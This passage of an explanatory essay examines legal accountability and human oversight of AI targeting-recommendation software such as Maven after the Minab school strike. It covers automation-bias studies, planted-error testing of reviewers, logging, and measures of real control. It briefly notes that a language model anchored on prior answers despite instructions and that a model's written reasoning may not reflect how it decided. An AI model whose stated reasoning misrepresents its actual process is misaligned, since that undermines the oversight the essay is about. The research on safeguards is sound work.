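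A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says that responsibility "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". That is a fair statement of policy, but it does not mean anyone will be convicted when a recommendation that a person reviewed is wrong.

An approver commits a war crime by intentionally attacking civilians, or by launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. An approver who honestly believed a warehouse held rockets usually lacks the necessary intent. Some courts also accept recklessness, the standard the UN mission applied to Minab. Carelessness normally leads to lesser penalties. In 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but prosecuted none, because it found that they had not known the building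 was a hospital.

Commanders can be guilty if they failed to act when they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes. But this requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. If every officer was honestly mistaken, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Prosecutors would have a better case if the commander had made a decision of his own, such as lowering the threshold for nominations after learning that half of them were wrong.

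Splitting the work between organisations makes it even harder to blame any individual. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners misidentified it as a Yugoslav arms agency. Their databases still listed the embassy at an old address. The committee on the Yugoslavia bombing concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for receiving the wrong target. It also considered blaming senior leaders inappropriate, because another agency had given them wrong information. A commander whose information came from a DSS could make a similar argument.

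Developers are further from the attack, so a prosecutor would generally have to prove that they knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Civil claims face other obstacles. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis, but a US appeals court rejected their claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

A 1988 Supreme Court ruling also shields a military supplier from liability for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. The warning requirement at least gives the engineer in the warehouse case a reason to tell the army that her software counts copied reports twice.

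The state is the easiest party to hold responsible in principle. It is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, and it can breach the law by failing to take feasible precautions, even if nobody intended harm. The obstacle is finding a court with authority over it. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over Flight 655, but the two governments settled in 1996 before any judgment. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

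## What would make human control more than a signature?

Courts rarely punish honest mistakes, so most protection against wrong recommendations has to come before the strike, from how armed forces organise the review. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

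Researchers have tried many methods to make people review AI advice more carefully, with mixed results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. These methods helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies tested novices, and none of the evidence below comes from a working targeting staff.

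### Judging before seeing the advice

An analyst could watch the raw drone video and write down her own estimate before the software's box or score appears, so the software's advice cannot be her starting point.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of showing an AI's answers to 19 veterinary radiologists, who searched 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers alongside each image, and eight recorded their own answers first. Those who judged first agreed with 65% of the AI's positive flags, compared with 71% for the others. On findings that experts seldom dispute, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. With so few participants, that four-point gap could be chance. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, so judging first took no extra time.

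The drawback of judging first is that people may cling to their answer. The radiologists who judged first changed their minds in only about 5% of disagreements, although the AI was more accurate than they were. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar drawback in a randomised trial with 70 doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on difficult cases, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The three-point difference could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did clearly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

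Other ways of making people think first have also had modest effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found that most differences in over-reliance between designs were not statistically significant. Judging first therefore makes most sense where a wrong approval is much worse than a missed target, as with a planned strike in a town.

It also lets a force measure how much the software influences its staff. Psychologists use a ratio called the weight of advice:

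weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

An analyst who moved from 50% to 70% after seeing the software's estimate of 80% gave its advice a weight of 20/30, or about 0.67. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it. An average weight of 0.7 when the advice is right and 0.2 when it is wrong would show good judgement, but 0.7 in both cases would mean she cannot tell right advice from wrong.

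A simpler measure is how often wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, then repeated the task two weeks later with AI help. The rate of such reversals was about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but did not make reversals more frequent.

None of this helps with buildings the software never shows anyone. A force could mix a few of the buildings the software set aside into the analyst's queue, unmarked, and see what she finds.

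### Dates, origins and confidence

The screen could show when and how each piece of information was collected. Just Security reports that the officers who created the coordinates for Minab did not check the outdated data against current imagery, which showed the building's civilian use. A visible date might have prompted them to check the imagery.

The date when somebody last *observed* a fact is more useful than the date when somebody last reviewed it. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" date might have reassured everyone. To avoid covering the screen with dates, the software could highlight the oldest fact on which the recommendation depends.

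Showing each report's origin would let the analyst recognise a copy, but only if the origin is preserved by every program that handles the report, including any language model that rewrites it.

Confidence scores need similar care. In the X-ray experiment, the AI put a red triangle beside any finding it scored at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw its answers from the start identified 20% of the findings it scored between 55% and 59%, but 48% of those it scored between 60% and 65%. The scores were almost the same, so much of the jump probably came from the triangle. The radiologists could also see the score, which suggests that adding a number beside a yellow box would not cancel the effect of the box.

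An alternative is to replace the box with a track record, such as "12 of the last 30 buildings with this score in this district were military". In districts where nobody has been able to establish what the buildings were, the screen should show that the score is untested.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong advice, as Bansal and colleagues found. One possible reason, suggested by research cited in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), is that explanations stop people from blindly accepting wrong advice only if they make checking it easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting it.

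An analyst can't check a system's claim that "traffic patterns are consistent with rocket storage" unless the system links to its evidence, such as a twelve-second clip of soldiers unloading a long object. With the clip, she can see whether the object is a crate of rockets or a roll of carpet.

The software could also present the best case against its own recommendation. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), researchers gave people supporting explanations when their trust in the AI was low and counter-arguments when it was high, which reduced misplaced reliance. Making people pause over the advice when their trust was high also improved their decisions. An army probably couldn't ask officers to rate their trust during a battle, but it could trigger a pause after a long run of approvals. If every target came with the same stock counter-arguments, people would soon stop reading them.

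### A second reviewer with different sources

A second reviewer adds little by looking at the same screen. Suppose that two reviewers each catch 80% of wrong recommendations. If their mistakes are independent, only four of 100 wrong recommendations get past both. But if 50 of the 100 come from a database that both reviewers trust, those 50 get through, along with about two of the other 50.

The second reviewer therefore needs other sources and preferably a different question. She could receive only the warehouse's coordinates and the question "Who uses this area, and when?" instead of "Is this warehouse a valid target?" The Pentagon had a programme that could have supported such work. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon's 2022 civilian-harm strategy called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. The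 Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that its policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year, but this is their judgement rather than a measured result.

A language model could do some of this work, provided it does not see the first answer. Everett and colleagues instructed their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's opinion, but the instruction was evidently not enough to make its analysis independent. When the doctor's answers were already in the prompt, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model went first.

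A second reviewer also needs the authority to hold a target back. Otherwise a hurried commander can treat her objection as a comment.

### Planted errors

Airports have a direct way of measuring alertness. Software inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-rays of real bags and identifies each fake as soon as the screener responds. Supervisors learn how many of these threats each screener catches, and screeners see threats often enough to keep looking.

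Regular exposure to errors matters because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer whose software is right 99% of the time is in a similar position, because only 1% of its outputs contain an error to find.

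A targeting staff could in the same way plant false nominations, such as a clinic labelled as a barracks or a report that copies another. It should also plant cases in which the software fails to flag a school, to test whether reviewers notice omissions. Including nominations known to be correct would identify a reviewer who catches errors by refusing everything.

The number of planted errors needs to be fairly large. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 scores 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Scores for a whole unit would therefore be more reliable than scores for one person over a few weeks.

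Planting errors to test reviewers carries risks that airports do not face. A false nomination must never reach a weapon, so the system should give it coordinates that no weapon will accept and remove it before final approval. Reviewers might learn to recognise the fakes, or dismiss a real anomaly as another test. A high score shows only how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

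### Limits, logs and training

A cap on recommendations per reviewer would protect the time for checking. If each check takes nine minutes, as for the warehouse, an analyst who spends six hours of a shift on checks can complete 40. Checking 1,000 recommendations a day would therefore require 25 analyst shifts.

The evidence for capping the number of targets is indirect. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research that people anchor more strongly on AI advice when time is short. Commanders could evade a cap by counting a whole compound as one target, so each aim point should count toward it. A cap also wouldn't help much if careers depended on output. Amoroso and colleagues quote an Israeli source who said that officers were judged by how many targets they managed to generate.

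Logs would record the first judgement, the sources people opened, the final decision, the reasons and, later, what was really there. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep such records, along with readable traces of the AI's reasoning, and to name one accountable person for each engagement. The logs would let people compare refusals with approvals and find out which were mistakes. But a log can show only that a reviewer opened a video, not that he watched it, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. If officers expect the logs to be used only to blame them, they will write reasons that protect themselves.

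Training works better for some errors than for others, as Skitka's students showed. Kahn and colleagues could not prove that training explained the West Point cadets' better results. The order of lessons may also matter, since *Bias in the Loop* cites research that people rely on a system more, and make more errors, if they see its strengths before its weaknesses. A course on MSS could therefore start with the system's failures. Amoroso and colleagues want training to teach "reflective skepticism" rather than just familiarity with procedures. Staff would also need regular practice without the software, because a person who has never assessed a building unaided has little to compare the software's advice with.

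### What changed in Maven after Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to MSS after the school strike, according to The Yeshiva World's September 2026 summary of a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess underlying intelligence, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. The military added more open-source intelligence, which could include maps, business listings and social media, to show civilian activity around a target. It also strengthened procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

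These changes address the causes of the Minab strike fairly directly. Some staff had wrongly expected Maven to flag stale records, and now it is supposed to. But staff also have more reason to trust a record that has no flag. If they stop checking by hand, the change helps only if the flags catch more stale records than people used to. There is no public figure for how many the flags catch.

The software still cannot correct the military's official database, and with good reason, because an automatic edit could turn one mistaken detection into an official fact for every user. But this means an analyst can remove a school from today's plan while the database still lists it as a barracks, and another headquarters or program may nominate it as a target next month.

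The problem affects far more than one entry. The Decoder, summarising the Los Angeles Times, reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and that target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Until the official database's delayed replacement arrives, flagging a record could at least put it on hold for all users, with a named official responsible for resolving the flag by a deadline.

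Software that checks other software may share its faults. Both programs may use the same database, the same old images or the same language model. Suppose that 60 of 100 wrong recommendations come from bad records and 40 from misread images. A checker that accepts the records as correct but catches 80% of misread images will stop 32 errors and let 68 through. A test that used only misread images would put its catch rate at 80%, although it catches only 32% of all the errors.

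Open sources are useful because they come from outside the military, but they can be incomplete or false. A village clinic may have no website, and an enemy could invent a school online to protect a barracks. A listing should therefore prompt someone to look at the building again, and a missing listing should not count as evidence that the building is military.

### The warehouse, reviewed again

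On Monday morning, the analyst opens a queue of buildings with no boxes or scores. It includes the warehouse and a few buildings the software set aside. She watches the video, notes heavy lorries at night, and puts the chance that the warehouse is military at 30%.

The screen then shows the software's figure of 80%, with the origins of both reports. She sees that the second report is a copy and marks it as one, and the figure falls to 40%, below the 75% that a nomination needs. The database lists the building as a "military store", but the observation behind that entry is eight years old. She sends the nomination back for more evidence, and doing so does not count against her or the software team.

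That night a drone films the building. An analyst who has not seen the nomination reports soldiers moving long crates under guard, a sight 20 times as likely at a military building as at a civilian one. The odds that the building is military rise from 6:9 to 120:9, a probability of about 93%.

Meanwhile, the second reviewer has received only the coordinates. She learns from local maps and websites which days the market opens, and she finds a nursery behind the warehouse that is missing from the no-strike list. She adds both to the file.

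On Wednesday the lawyer and the commander read a single page. It lists the 93% and the evidence behind it, how old the oldest important fact is, the nursery's hours, and a range of expected deaths for each method of attack. The commander writes two sentences on why destroying the rockets justifies that risk. He chooses a small bomb and an hour when the market and the nursery are closed, although more people will then be at home in the flats across the road. No safeguard can make that choice for him, but he makes it knowing the evidence and the expected deaths.

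An hour before the attack, an officer with authority to stop it checks live video. Afterwards, staff record what the building contained, and the database's owners correct the entry and add the nursery to the no-strike list.

### Can a force afford the time?

Commanders can object that an enemy will not wait for all this, and that people die when a launcher escapes. For some targets they are right. The effort should therefore match the time available and the harm that a mistake would cause.

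| Target | Time available | Checks before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | Seconds | Officers choose the settings in advance and supervise |
| Launcher in open desert | Minutes | One person checks live video and the no-strike list |
| Launcher in a town street | Minutes | The same, plus a second person who looks only for civilians |
| Warehouse or compound | Days or more | The full review |

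The full review takes less work than it may seem. If each target needs two hours of work, 50 people could review 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, but the Minab compound had probably been on file for years, which would have left time to review it beforehand.

Speed also has to serve some purpose. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (quoted in O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This weakens the claim that a high rate of strikes justifies skipping checks, though it does not show that a slower campaign would have gone better.

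The weak point of a tiered system is that commanders can call every target urgent. A force could guard against this by logging the reason for each urgent approval and counting how many of those targets had been on file for more than a day.

### Measuring whether control is real

A refusal rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and two reviewers each refuse 100, a rate of 10%. One refuses 90 wrong recommendations and ten correct ones, so she approves ten wrong ones. The other refuses 100 at random and approves about 90 wrong ones. If commanders made 10% a target, reviewers could meet it without reading anything. A good reviewer's refusal rate should also fall when the software improves.

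Better measures would follow the four working conditions for control:

| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Understands the advice | Share of approvers who can state, when asked at random, what a nomination rests on and how old the evidence is |
| Has independent information | Share of approvals in which someone used a source that the software had not supplied |
| Has time | Share of approvals in which staff finished every required check |
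| Can refuse | Later postings and promotions of officers who refused, compared with those who approved |

Two further figures would show whether these conditions improve decisions. One is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, together with the share of correct nominations they wrongly refuse. The other is how often reviewers abandon a correct first judgement after receiving wrong advice. A unit that catches 85% of planted errors and wrongly refuses 10% of good nominations is probably exercising real control, while one that catches only 15% of the errors is mostly approving nominations without effective review.

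Someone outside the unit should plant the errors and keep the scores, because commanders have an interest in their units scoring well. The Pentagon could report the totals to Congress without revealing any target's location.
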